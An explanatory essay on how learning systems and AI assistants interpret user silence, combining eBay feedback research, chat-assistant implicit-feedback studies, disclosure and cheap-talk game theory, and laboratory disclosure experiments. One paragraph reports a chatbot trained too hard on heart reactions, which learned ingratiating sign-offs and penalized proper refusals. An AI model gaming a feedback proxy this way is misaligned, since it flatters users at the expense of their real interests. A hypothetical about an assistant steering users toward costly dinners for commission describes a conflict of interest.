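These reasons support different inferences. People are about as likely to be distracted after a good dinner as after a bad one, so distraction makes silence less informative without suggesting that the dinner was good or bad. The effort of giving feedback keeps people with weak opinions quiet, so silence suggests a dinner that was neither wonderful nor terrible. Whether people withhold a preference depends on the subject, and the preference they withhold can be very strong.

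The learner can't tell these reasons apart by counting. Suppose Dana gives a thumbs-up after 40 dinners out of 100 and says nothing after the other 60. She may have liked all 100 and rated only 40, or she may have liked only 40, given each of those a thumbs-up and kept quiet about the 60 she disliked. The record would look the same either way, so even a thousand more dinners wouldn't show which is true. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and solving it requires either another source of information or an assumption about how she behaves.

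I-SABL uses a person's explicit feedback to interpret their silence, and assumes that silence means the same thing everywhere. Suppose Dana complains about noisy restaurants and rarely comments on quiet ones. I-SABL would infer that she is punishment-focused, meaning that her silence signals approval. It would then mistake her deliberate silence about wine bars for approval, because it learned what her silence means from subjects she discusses freely. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may mean different things in different parts of a task, and leave this to future work.

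### Missing ratings on eBay

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, addressed the identification problem using data from 51,062 rare-coin auctions held on eBay in 2002, when buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. Sellers left a rating in 77 percent of the auctions and buyers in 68 percent. About 99 percent of those ratings were positive, which is hard to reconcile with the number of complaints about online auctions that US regulators were receiving.

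They first proved that no amount of such data can reveal how satisfied people are if traders might post any rating after any outcome. They therefore assumed that traders either post the rating that matches their experience or post nothing. They could then estimate satisfaction because two people can rate each sale and their experiences tend to be related. For instance, if buyers are unusually quiet in sales that sellers complain about, the quiet buyers were probably unhappy too. Each side can give one of three ratings or stay silent, and the frequencies of the 16 possible combinations are enough to solve for the model's 15 unknown probabilities. A fuller version also uses the order and timing of the ratings.

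In the fuller model, an estimated 78.9 percent of buyers were satisfied, 20.4 percent were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7 percent were very dissatisfied. When the seller had not yet posted a rating, the estimated probability that a buyer would post one was 0.68 for satisfied buyers, 0.03 for mildly dissatisfied buyers and 0.79 for very dissatisfied buyers. Because there were so few very dissatisfied buyers, the probability for them could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.97.

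These figures show that eBay buyers who left no feedback were less likely to be satisfied than buyers overall. About 40,300 buyers were satisfied and 34,260 left positive ratings, so roughly 6,000 satisfied buyers said nothing. They made up only about 37 percent of the 16,448 silent buyers, while 79 percent of all buyers were satisfied. Almost all the other silent buyers were only mildly dissatisfied, because people who had been badly treated usually said so.

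Some of this silence was deliberate. Once a seller had left a positive rating, satisfied buyers posted ratings at more than three times their earlier rate, while mildly dissatisfied buyers posted only about a third as often as before. Very dissatisfied buyers became about two and a half times as likely to complain. Dellarocas and Wood explain that sellers could rate each sale only once, so buyers no longer had to fear retaliation after the seller had rated them.

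This finding also gives reason to doubt the assumption that people post the truth or nothing. The researchers defend it by arguing that most pairs of traders never meet again, so they gain nothing by lying. But a buyer who keeps a mild complaint to herself in return for a good rating might just as easily post a good rating she doesn't mean. The model would then count her as satisfied, and the true share of unhappy buyers would be higher than estimated.

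Dispute records offer a check that doesn't depend on the model. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), a blog post about a later study, eBay handled 44 million US transactions in October 2011. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39 percent of them, but 1 percent led to a formal dispute. At least six in ten disputes therefore came with no negative feedback. The study attributes this silence to the risk that complaining in public will bring harassment or even a lawsuit.

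### Unrated conversations with chat assistants

People rate chat assistants far less often than they rated coin dealers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of the coding assistant Cider Chat for nine weeks and found that they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 0.6 percent of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that about 0.1 percent of messages on the Meta AI chatbot received a "Love Reaction", a heart users can attach to a reply. A system that learns from these ratings needs a way to handle the more than 99 percent of replies that receive none.

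At Meta, Han and colleagues labeled replies with a heart as 1 and replies without one as 0, and trained a model to predict the label. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users later gave. But people often give hearts to end a conversation warmly, and they rarely give them to a chatbot that has refused a request, even when it was right to refuse. The model therefore sometimes penalized proper refusals. When the researchers trained a chatbot to score well on these predictions, hearts rose by up to 28 percent. When they pushed the training too far, the chatbot also kept signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues describe hearts as a practical stand-in for satisfaction, and these side effects arose because the two don't always match.

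Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, argue against counting silence as dislike. Their example is copying an answer, which people often do with useful facts but seldom with small talk, however much they enjoy it. Suppose 60 percent of people like an answer, and those who dislike it never copy it. If nine in ten of those who like it copy it, there is a 13 percent chance that someone who didn't copy it liked it. If one in ten copy it, the chance is 57 percent.

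Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates how likely people are to like each answer and how likely they are to act if they do. It then divides each silence among three explanations: the person liked the answer but wasn't going to copy anything, disliked it but would have copied a better one, or disliked it and wasn't going to copy anything. The researchers tested this on three sets of rated answers, hiding some of the ratings to imitate silence and measuring how much of the variation in the true ratings each method predicted. Counting silence as dislike predicted 12, 15 and 55 percent, while ImplicitRM predicted 31, 52 and 79 percent.

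The identification problem remains. The method is provably unbiased if its estimates of these possibilities are correct, but the data directly show only how often people copy an answer, which is the product of how often they like it and how often they copy answers they like. An answer that people rarely copy may be unpopular, or it may be popular with people who rarely copy. The simulations also assumed more feedback than Meta AI gets, where one in a thousand messages receives a heart. Even at the lowest rate tested, simulated users responded to one in ten answers they liked.

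A more cautious learner can ignore silence. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small language models that shopped for simulated users by day and retrained each night on the attempts those users seemed to approve of. A separate model judged the users' reactions and classed silence and vague replies as unclear, so the shopping model did not train on those attempts. With the strictest version of this judge, four out of five shopping models performed nearly as well for two weeks as models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, they had declined to the level of models that graded their own work. Their training examples were still accurate, but there were too few. An earlier, less strict judge mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of its five models collapsed.

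Other developers look for evidence in what the user types next. In *Reading Between the Lines*, the researchers could judge about 67 percent of conversations from the tone of later messages. In the remaining third, the user asked a single question and left, either with a working answer or having given up. Hao and colleagues' assistant, described earlier, treats a user who carries on without correcting it as content. Different systems thus treat an unrated answer as a failure, a success or no evidence, and users have no easy way of knowing which.

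### When people know that silence counts

All the methods that interpret silence estimate a person's habits from past behavior and rely on those habits continuing. But the habits may change once people find out how a learner interprets their silence. Cederborg and colleagues came close to testing this in the Pac-Man study. After the first round, they told half of their participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same moves again, in videos flipped left to right so that they looked new.

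On one of the two game boards, learners that used the first round of feedback scored 413 points on average, compared with 354 for learners with no teacher. The average was 410 with feedback from people who were told that silence meant "could do better", but only 371 with feedback from people who were told it meant "no mistake", which removed most of the benefit of having a teacher. The differences on the other board were in the same direction but smaller. The new instructions also told people when to press each button, so the study can't separate the effect of knowing how Pac-Man interprets silence from the effect of following instructions. It does show that a few sentences about silence can change how useful people's feedback is.

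Those participants were all trying to help, but the outcome with Dana depends on what she wants. Suppose she has been reward-focused, and the assistant has correctly learned to lower its probability that she liked a dinner from 0.50 to 0.14 when she says nothing. If she finds this out and wants to be understood, she can rate every dinner she likes and use silence as an effortless "no". The correct probability after a silence is then 0.05, so the assistant's old estimate is slightly too high but does no harm.

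If she wants to hide that she no longer drinks, the same discovery gives her a reason to make her silence less informative. The assistant would now take silence about a wine bar as a sign that she disliked it, so she also stops rating most of the dinners she enjoys. Silence becomes equally likely after good and bad dinners, so the probability that she enjoyed an unrated dinner should be 0.50. The assistant still estimates it at 0.14 and starts to avoid restaurants she loves. It could infer her new habits from newer data, but she has left it few ratings.

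## When withholding works in theory

Dana's silence protected her because the assistant kept interpreting it based on her old habits. A better assistant would expect her to hide things, and Dana would take that into account. Disclosure games, in which the sender can stay silent but not lie, model this mutual anticipation, and in the simplest of them the sender can't hide anything.

### How silence unravels

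Suppose the assistant gets Dana a better table the larger it believes her restaurant budget is, and she always wants a better table. Her budget is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the assistant at first considers all five equally likely. Dana can prove her budget with a bank statement, which she can't forge, or say nothing. The assistant then chooses a table based on the average budget it expects.

If nobody showed a statement, the assistant would estimate every budget at 3, and people with budgets of 4 or 5 would do better to show theirs. Once they do, only people with budgets of 1, 2 or 3 still withhold their statements. Their average budget is 2, so people with a budget of 3 have a reason to show theirs too. The table shows this process through to its end.

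| Budgets of people who stay silent | Estimate after silence | Who gains by revealing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

People with a budget of 1 gain nothing by staying silent, because the assistant correctly infers that their budget is 1.

Buyers can infer what a vague statement leaves out in the same way, as Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. In his example, a seller labels boxes that hold from 0 to 100 apples. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. A box with no label is presumably empty.

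Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result without going through the steps. A sender can always prove her true value, so she never has to accept an estimate below it. The receiver's estimates must be right on average, so if it underestimates nobody, it can't overestimate anybody either. The receiver therefore assumes that anything withheld is as unfavorable as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

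The argument depends on five premises:

- The sender can prove what she reveals.
- Revealing it costs nothing.
- The receiver knows that the sender has the information.
- The receiver reasons correctly about why someone would stay silent.
- Everyone agrees on which value is the worst one to be taken for.

A receiver that uses naive inference wrongly treats silence as unrelated to what the sender is withholding. A naive assistant would estimate every silent person's budget at 3, so people with budgets of 1 or 2 would never reveal them. The same can happen with a partly naive assistant, whose estimate lies halfway between 3 and the correct average for the people who are silent. If people with budgets of 1 and 2 stay silent, their average is 1.5 and the assistant estimates 2.25, so neither group gains by speaking up. Laboratory experiments can test whether people actually draw the skeptical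 conclusion.

### When revealing has a cost

Dana may not want to search for a bank statement or hand it to a company. To see how this reluctance changes the result, suppose every budget from 0 to 1 is equally likely and a person's benefit equals the assistant's estimate of their budget. Revealing a budget now reduces that benefit by c. Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, describe this model, which Verrecchia published in 1983 to explain why firms withhold information from investors.

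People reveal their budgets if they are above some threshold T. A person exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between revealing, which gives her T − c, and staying silent, which gives her the average of everyone below T. With equally likely values, that average is T/2, so:

T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c

If the cost is 0.1, everyone with a budget below 0.2 stays silent and the assistant estimates their budgets at 0.1. That estimate is right on average, but the assistant can't tell a budget of 0.02 from one of 0.18. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody reveals anything.

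Disclosure doesn't benefit senders as a group, because the average estimate is 0.5 whether or not they reveal their budgets. When revealing costs 0.1, four in five senders still do it, which leaves the group 0.08 worse off on average than if everyone had kept quiet. Smith points out that a firm in this position would prefer to commit to never disclosing.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) proved in *Random Disclosure Costs* that full revelation can survive disclosure costs on a scale that starts at zero, as long as nobody's cost exceeds her own value. This contradicts the common claim among economists that any disclosure cost leads to some withholding. Suppose revealing a budget costs a quarter of it. If the largest budget among the people who stay silent is T, the person who has it gets T/2 from silence but would keep three-quarters of T by revealing it. She therefore reveals it, and silence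 unravels as before. A fixed cost prevents this because it exceeds the values of people near the bottom of the scale.

Costs also vary in ways that only the sender knows, as when Dana is on a crowded train. Suppose the cost is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, which still averages 0.1. By the same reasoning, the estimate after silence rises from 0.10 to 0.14, and the share of people who stay silent rises from 20 to 24 percent. Someone with a budget of 0.15 and no cost reveals it, while someone with a budget of 0.30 and a cost of 0.2 does not. This pattern is impossible in the fixed-cost model but appears in real disclosures. Bertomeu and colleagues found that many of the earnings forecasts companies issued contained bad news, and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely.

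Bertomeu and colleagues also found that silence can have more than one consistent interpretation. In an example with a fixed cost of 3 and values drawn from two overlapping groups, the estimate after silence could be about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. Each is correct if senders expect it. If they expect a high estimate, for example, people with fairly high values also stay silent, which makes the high estimate correct. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the highest estimate is the most plausible, because a sender could propose that the receiver interpret her silence that way, and the people who would gain from the proposal are exactly those whose silence would make it correct. Even a learner that knew everyone's costs would need an argument like this to decide what silence means.

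Limits on attention have a milder effect. In a variant of Milgrom's model, a salesman knows several facts about a product but the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer concludes only that the rest are no more favorable than these. If Dana rates just her two favorite dinners each month, the assistant should assume she liked the others less, but not that she hated them.

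### When there may be nothing to reveal

Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested another model in which the buyer can't tell how much the salesman knows, but did not work it out. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their firm's share price but not its earnings. One of his answers was that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

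Suppose Dana has a bank statement with probability q, whatever her budget. Without one, she can't prove what her budget is or that she has no statement. Revealing a statement is free again.

A person with a statement shows it if her budget is above the estimate the assistant makes after silence, so that estimate is also the threshold, T. Two groups stay silent. A share 1 − q of people have no statement, and their average budget is ½. A share qT have a statement and a budget below T, and their average is T/2. The estimate is the weighted average of the two:

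T = [(1 − q) × ½ + qT × T/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qT]

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0

Its positive solution is:

T = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) ÷ q

If three-quarters of people have statements, T = (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 1/3. Half of all people are then silent. Of these, half have no statement and an average budget of 1/2, and half are hiding a statement and have an average budget of 1/6. The assistant's estimate of 1/3 is therefore correct on average for the silent group, but wrong for nearly everyone in it. It is too high by an average of 1/6 for the people who are hiding, and their silence makes it too low by the same average amount for people with no statement.

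Even when 99 percent of people have a statement (q = 0.99), those with budgets below 1/11 still withhold it, so they can't be told apart from the one percent who have none.

No pattern of silence would produce an average below 1/3, a result Smith credits to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer. An assistant that uses this estimate will therefore never overestimate silent people as a group, even if they don't behave as the theory predicts. But this guarantee depends on the assistant knowing q. If 95 percent of people actually have statements and the assistant still estimates silent people at 1/3, those below 1/3 will hide theirs, and the true average among the silent will be about 0.21.

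People can also disclose evidence later that they first withheld. Suppose Dana has a budget of 0.25 and stays silent because the assistant estimates it at 1/3. The assistant then learns that her employer has cut salaries and lowers its estimate to 0.20. Dana now gains by showing her statement, but doing so reveals that she was withholding it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes this as a way to detect withholding by managers, who may disclose bad news once investors expect worse.

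In Dye's model, people get evidence by luck, but they can also choose what to find out. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who wants the receiver's estimate to be high and secretly chooses what to learn before she communicates. If she can prove at least some news that is better than what the receiver already believes, she reveals everything she has learned and influences the receiver by staying ignorant of the rest. This holds even if she can prove only part of what she knows, which would usually prevent unraveling if the information had simply come to her. Dana, for example, could keep her finances vague by not checking her balance.

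### When proving more brings nothing better

Unraveling starts with the people with the highest values, who reveal them to get a better response. This assumes that the receiver always has a slightly better response to give. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) examines what happens when the receiver has only a few possible responses.

In one example, a seller profits only if a buyer takes a product together with an add-on, which she does if she expects the product's quality to be at least 0.75. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller can prove anything true about it. If it is at least 0.5, he proves only that. The average quality is then 0.75, so the buyer takes both. A seller whose product has a quality of 0.95 could prove that too, but he would make the same sale for the same profit. Because he proves only that the quality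 is at least 0.5, a seller with a quality of 0.55 can also make the sale, which he would lose if the buyer knew the truth.

Full revelation is still an equilibrium here, but no longer the only one. The same may well be true for restaurant assistants. If Dana's assistant sorts its users into ordinary and premium customers, a user already sure of premium treatment has no reason to prove how large her budget is.

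### Tastes have no agreed worst value

Everyone in the budget example wants the assistant to think her budget is large, so a skeptical assistant can assume that someone who says nothing has a small one. With tastes, no answer is worse than another. Some people want mild food and others want it hot, so the assistant can't assume the worst if Dana doesn't say how spicy she likes her food.

Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extended Milgrom's result to situations like this, in which different senders want different responses. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) developed the idea further for groups of people who share information and then act. Economists call the possible values of a sender's private information types. The key condition is that every message, including silence, has a worst-case type, which no other type that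 could have sent the message would want to be mistaken for. The receiver can then treat anyone who is vague as the worst-case type, so senders gain nothing by being vague.

To see when the condition holds for tastes, suppose for now that Dana could prove hers. Tastes for spice run from 0 to 1, and the assistant orders food as hot as it thinks she likes it. If she also wants the dish to match her taste, every type is a worst-case type, because nobody wants the assistant to mistake her taste. Full revelation still holds, and silence can mean whatever the two sides expect it to mean. If the assistant treats silence as "medium", only people who like medium will keep quiet. If speaking up takes effort, people whose tastes are near medium will keep quiet too. For example, if a person's loss is the square of the distance between the dish and her taste, and the effort of speaking up adds 0.01 to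 that loss, she stays silent when her taste is within 0.1 of the default. A learner can safely treat silence as contentment in this situation.

The condition can hold even when the two sides disagree. Suppose the assistant orders food, and each person wants her dish 0.1 hotter than the assistant would choose if it knew her taste. The worst-case type is then the person with the mildest taste. Anyone else who tells the truth gets a dish 0.1 too mild, and she would get an even milder one if the assistant took her for someone with a milder taste. Silence therefore unravels as it did with budgets.

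No interpretation of silence will make everyone reveal their preferences if each group would rather be treated like the other. Suppose the assistant pushes expensive bottles on wine drinkers and sends non-drinkers to dull juice bars. Each group would prefer the other's treatment, or any compromise between the two, to its own. Non-drinkers will stay silent if the assistant assumes that silent people drink, and drinkers will stay silent if it assumes that they don't. If it treats silent people to a compromise, both groups will stay silent.

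Dana wants to hide that she has stopped drinking, but the AI may infer this from her silence about wine, because drinkers are happy to mention it to get better wine bar recommendations. Suppose half of all users drink, three in four drinkers mention wine, and non-drinkers never do. Dana's silence then raises the probability that she doesn't drink from 50 to 80 percent. If only one in four drinkers mentioned wine, the probability would rise only to 57 percent. Her silence protects her better when more people with nothing to hide are silent too.

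A worst-case type makes full revelation possible, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) studied cases in which such a type exists but a sender never gains by revealing her exact type. In one of their examples, one side proposes a policy and the other can veto it. To apply this to Dana, suppose the assistant earns a commission on the bill. Dana has an ideal price for dinner, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If her ideal is $80, a $160 dinner is as bad as staying at home. An assistant that knew this would propose the $160 dinner, and she would gain nothing by going out.

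If nobody reveals anything, the assistant earns most by proposing a $100 dinner, which everyone with an ideal of $50 or more accepts. Dana then pays only $20 more than she would like. Partial disclosure works even better for some people. If those with ideals of up to $50 prove only that their ideal is in that range, the assistant will offer them a $50 dinner and still offer everyone else a $100 one. Someone whose ideal is $40 then gets a dinner close to what she wants, whereas she would have refused the $100 one.

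Ali and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the sender could commit in advance to a rule for what the receiver learns, each rule would give the two sides a pair of payoffs. Almost any such pair also arises in an equilibrium of the ordinary disclosure game. Some of these equilibria are much better for the sender than full revelation, but others leave her worse off than if she couldn't disclose anything. Theory alone therefore can't predict how much people will reveal to a learner that uses what it knows against them.

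### Ratings as cheap talk

Dana can't prove how spicy she likes her food or how much she enjoyed a dinner. Grossman gives the claim that a product will "make the buyer happy" as an example of one that outsiders can't easily verify. A star rating is the same kind of claim, so it is closer to cheap talk than to disclosure.

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982). In the spice example, suppose again that tastes are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and that Dana wants her food 0.1 hotter than the assistant would make it if it knew her taste. She revealed her taste when she could prove it, but now she can only make claims without proof. If the assistant believed her, she would exaggerate by 0.1, so it can't trust precise claims.

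It can still learn something from broad ones. Suppose people with tastes below some cut, a, say "mild" and everyone else says "hot". The assistant responds with the average taste in each group, which is a/2 for "mild" and (1 + a)/2 for "hot". A person exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two, so the dish she wants, a + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

a + 0.1 = (2a + 1)/4, which gives a = 0.3

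People who say "mild" get 0.15 and people who say "hot" get 0.65. Someone at the cut wants 0.40, which is 0.25 from either.

A third message would add no information. Repeating the calculation with more messages shows that each range of tastes must be 0.4 longer than the one below it, or four times the disagreement between the two sides. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long, so even a five-star rating could convey no more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all five stars to have distinct meanings, the disagreement would have to be less than 0.025. If it were 0.25 or more, ratings would convey no information.

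The higher range is wider, so the assistant learns least from the claims people are most tempted to make. "Mild" narrows Dana's taste to a range 0.3 wide, while "hot" leaves a range 0.7 wide.

Two messages are still much better than none, cutting the assistant's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. But Dana would be better off if the assistant could check what she says. Her average squared loss is 0.041 with cheap talk and only 0.010 with proof, because being free to exaggerate keeps her from being precise. These figures assume that the assistant chooses its response after hearing from her. The result can change if the assistant commits to a rule in advance.

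### Which model fits which kind of feedback

Cheap talk is the best model for ratings, but it leaves out the effort of giving one. Because rating takes effort, the assistant must interpret both Dana's rating and her decision to give it. The model also assumes that the assistant knows how far her wishes differ from its own. An assistant that wrongly suspects exaggeration will ignore detail that an honest rater meant to give.

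Later behavior provides a partial check on ratings. If Dana gives a bar five stars and never goes back, the assistant has reason to doubt the rating. Similarly, Grossman's sellers can back up a claim of quality they can't prove directly by offering a warranty, which costs them money if the product breaks. But Dana loses nothing when her behavior contradicts her rating, so her five stars are less credible than a warranty.

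Dana has to live with the consequences of her corrections. If she asks for "somewhere quieter" when she doesn't want it, she has to eat there. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the case between checkable evidence and cheap talk, where people can lie but are penalized for it, and this fits corrections better than either extreme. Some corrections also contain facts that the assistant can check, such as the size of a bill. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, found that any equilibrium of a disclosure game can be interpreted as a combination of cheap-talk equilibria. For example, a bill might prove that dinner cost between $80 and $100, while Dana's claim that this was too much remains cheap talk.

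Disclosure costs explain why Dana leaves small complaints unspoken, but models based on these costs fit poorly in two ways. In these models, every sender wants to push the receiver's estimate in the same direction, whereas some people correct an assistant for booking places that are too loud and others for places that are too quiet. The sender in these models also benefits only through what the receiver infers, but Dana may correct a booking just to get a different dinner tonight, even if she would rather the assistant learned nothing from it.

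People can prove a skill by demonstrating it, as the pianist does, but they can usually fake a taste by giving something up. In the earlier restaurant example, a lavish Dana gives up 1 each time she eats at the noodle bar instead of the bistro. Suppose being taken for thrifty is worth 3 to her. If the assistant decides after two dinners, she gives up only 2 by faking, so Dana goes to the noodle bar whether she is lavish or thrifty, and the assistant learns nothing. If the assistant waits for four dinners, a lavish Dana would have to give up 4, so she would go to the noodle bar every time only if she were thrifty.

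The assistant has to know how much a user gives up by faking a preference, but that depends on the tastes it is trying to learn. If Dana is lavish but only slightly prefers the bistro, four dinners at the noodle bar are a small sacrifice and prove little.

The closest model of silence combines disclosure costs with Dye's model. A person who never saw the request for a rating resembles a sender with no evidence, and a person who couldn't be bothered to answer resembles one with a high cost. Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two by treating a lack of evidence as an infinite cost. Their framework also allows the cost to depend on what the sender is hiding, as Dana's cost does when the subject is wine.

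But these models require the learner to know how common each value is before anyone speaks. Suppose half of the people in the budget example are silent. If they are hiding low budgets as Dye's model predicts, q is 0.75 and the correct estimate is 1/3. If nobody is hiding anything, q is 0.50 and the correct estimate is 1/2. The assistant can tell which is true because it knows that a third of all budgets are below 1/3. If nobody ever reveals one of those, people must be hiding them. The assistant can't run this test for Dana's drinking because it doesn't know how many of its users have given up alcohol. If none of them ever mentions it, the assistant can't tell whether very few have given up alcohol or those who have are hiding it.

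## What disclosure experiments between people show

Withholding unravels only if receivers are suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people are, using a game much like the earlier example in which Dana can prove her budget, a whole number from 1 to 5, or say nothing.

### Silence about a secret number

Jin and colleagues ran their main sessions at Harvard Business School with 324 participants, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired people anonymously and drew a number from 1 to 5 for each pair, with every number equally likely. Only the sender saw the number, and then chose whether to report it. Senders couldn't lie because the software passed on the true number, and receivers knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps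 of one half.

A receiver earned 110 points for an exact guess and 90 for a guess that was off by one. Whatever the true number, a sender earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5 and lost 29 if the receiver guessed 1. Reporting was free. If everyone reasoned perfectly, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender didn't report.

The researchers compared three versions of the game. In one, people kept the same role throughout and got no feedback. In another, they also got no feedback, but the computer randomly reassigned roles each round, so nearly everyone played both. The third version also reassigned roles, and after each round both players saw the true number, whether the sender had reported it, and the receiver's guess.

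| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when senders skipped | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
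| Average guess when senders skipped | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

About 95 percent of senders with a 4 or 5 reported it, but more than half of those with a 2 withheld it. Receivers treated silence as bad news. Without feedback, they guessed about 2.25, which was below the 3 that a completely naive receiver would have guessed by averaging all five numbers, but still half a point too high.

Jin and colleagues calculate that this made withholding a 2 slightly more profitable on average than showing it. The difference was small because receivers in the versions without feedback guessed about 2.2 even when the sender had shown them a 2. The researchers suspect that some receivers felt guilty about how little those senders would earn.

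At the reporting rates in the fixed-role version, a receiver would have earned the most by guessing 1.5 after every silence. Always guessing 1, the fully skeptical response that the theory predicts, would have earned less than always guessing 2, because so many silent senders had a 2 or a 3.

The researchers found the same result in other settings. In a version with 84 new participants and secret numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the sender stayed silent, but the true average was 2.6. Jin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 212 participants at New York University, as they report in the appendix to the published paper. Receivers guessed 0.45 too high on average, compared with 0.48 in the same version at Harvard.

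### What each side believed

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked participants how they thought the other side had played. Senders in the fixed-role version estimated that receivers had guessed 2.27 on average when a number was withheld, and the actual average was 2.24. More than 85 percent of senders' choices were consistent with their estimates, meaning that they reported numbers above the guess they expected and withheld numbers below it.

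Receivers were less accurate. They knew that almost nobody reported a 1, but those in the fixed-role version thought senders reported only 27 percent of their 2s, when the true rate was 42 percent. They also underestimated the rate for 3s. As a result, they overestimated how many of the unreported numbers were 2s and 3s, and guessed too high when a sender reported nothing.

Generosity toward senders probably doesn't explain the high guesses. In the New York sessions, 26 people guessed again with no sender's earnings at stake, and their guesses rose slightly instead of falling, though the group was too small for a firm conclusion. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, receivers still earned about 9 percent less than they could have, compared with about 10 percent less at the original payoffs.

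Some people withheld numbers shrewdly as senders but were too trusting as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder, because a receiver has to imagine what senders would have done with each of the five numbers, while a sender has only one number and has to predict one guess.

### Learning what silence hides

In the last 15 rounds, receivers in the fixed-role version still guessed 0.59 too high after a silence. Those who had switched roles without feedback guessed 0.42 too high, so playing the sender didn't teach people how to interpret silence. With feedback, the error shrank to 0.03.

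Senders responded to these more skeptical receivers. In the last five rounds with feedback, they reported every 3 and two-thirds of their 2s, which is close to the predicted outcome.

Feedback worked by correcting specific mistakes. A receiver who learned that she had just guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time a sender withheld information. Jin and colleagues found no comparable effect on receivers who had guessed too low.

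General statistics about senders had no such effect. After round 45, the researchers told everyone who had been changing roles how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. From this, participants could calculate the average withheld number. Neither their reporting nor their guesses changed significantly over the next five rounds. In the version without feedback, the average guess went from 2.13 to 2.17, while the true average was 1.61.

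The experiment can't show exactly why one kind of information worked and the other didn't. Receivers got feedback on their own guess immediately after each of the 45 rounds. They got the statistics only once, at the end, and had to do some arithmetic to use them. Jin and colleagues accept that any of these differences could have mattered.

The feedback also didn't give people an accurate picture of senders. Participants who received it said that senders reported 32 percent of their 2s, when the true figure was 50 percent. They seem to have learned what to guess when a sender stayed silent without learning how senders decided when to stay silent. If so, they would probably have needed new feedback whenever senders changed their habits.

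### When nobody misreads silence

In Jin and colleagues' game, senders had good reason to withhold a 2 because receivers were too trusting. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) removed that reason in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* by replacing the receiver with a fixed rule, so any failure to disclose was due to the senders.

The 204 participants played workers in groups of six. Each worker had a different productivity and could reveal it for a fee of 100 points. Workers who revealed it earned their productivity minus the fee. Those who stayed silent earned the true average productivity of all silent workers in their group. Their pay therefore reflected a correct inference from silence, as it would if perfectly informed employers were competing for workers.

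Each group played 15 rounds, rotating through three markets with different productivities. The most demanding market had productivities of 200, 448, 510, 551, 582 and 607. If everyone stays silent, each worker earns the average, 483, so the most productive worker reveals and earns 507 instead. This lowers the average for the others to 458, so the next most productive worker reveals too, and this continues, as it did with budgets, until only the worker with a productivity of 200 is silent.

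The table shows how often workers in this market revealed their productivity, as reported in Benndorf's dissertation, *Privacy and Economics*, which includes the study. Some participants played a neutral version that called the productivity a "number". Others played a version that called it the worker's health status, and workers revealed it by buying a health certificate.

| Productivity | Predicted | "Number" | "Health status" |
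|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 448 | 100% | 35% | 32% |
| 510 | 100% | 71% | 44% |
| 551 | 100% | 78% | 65% |
| 582 | 100% | 91% | 81% |
| 607 | 100% | 96% | 85% |

Unraveling began as predicted but then tapered off. Across all three markets, workers in the neutral version stayed silent 21 percent of the time when they should have revealed, but revealed only 4 percent of the time when they should have stayed silent.

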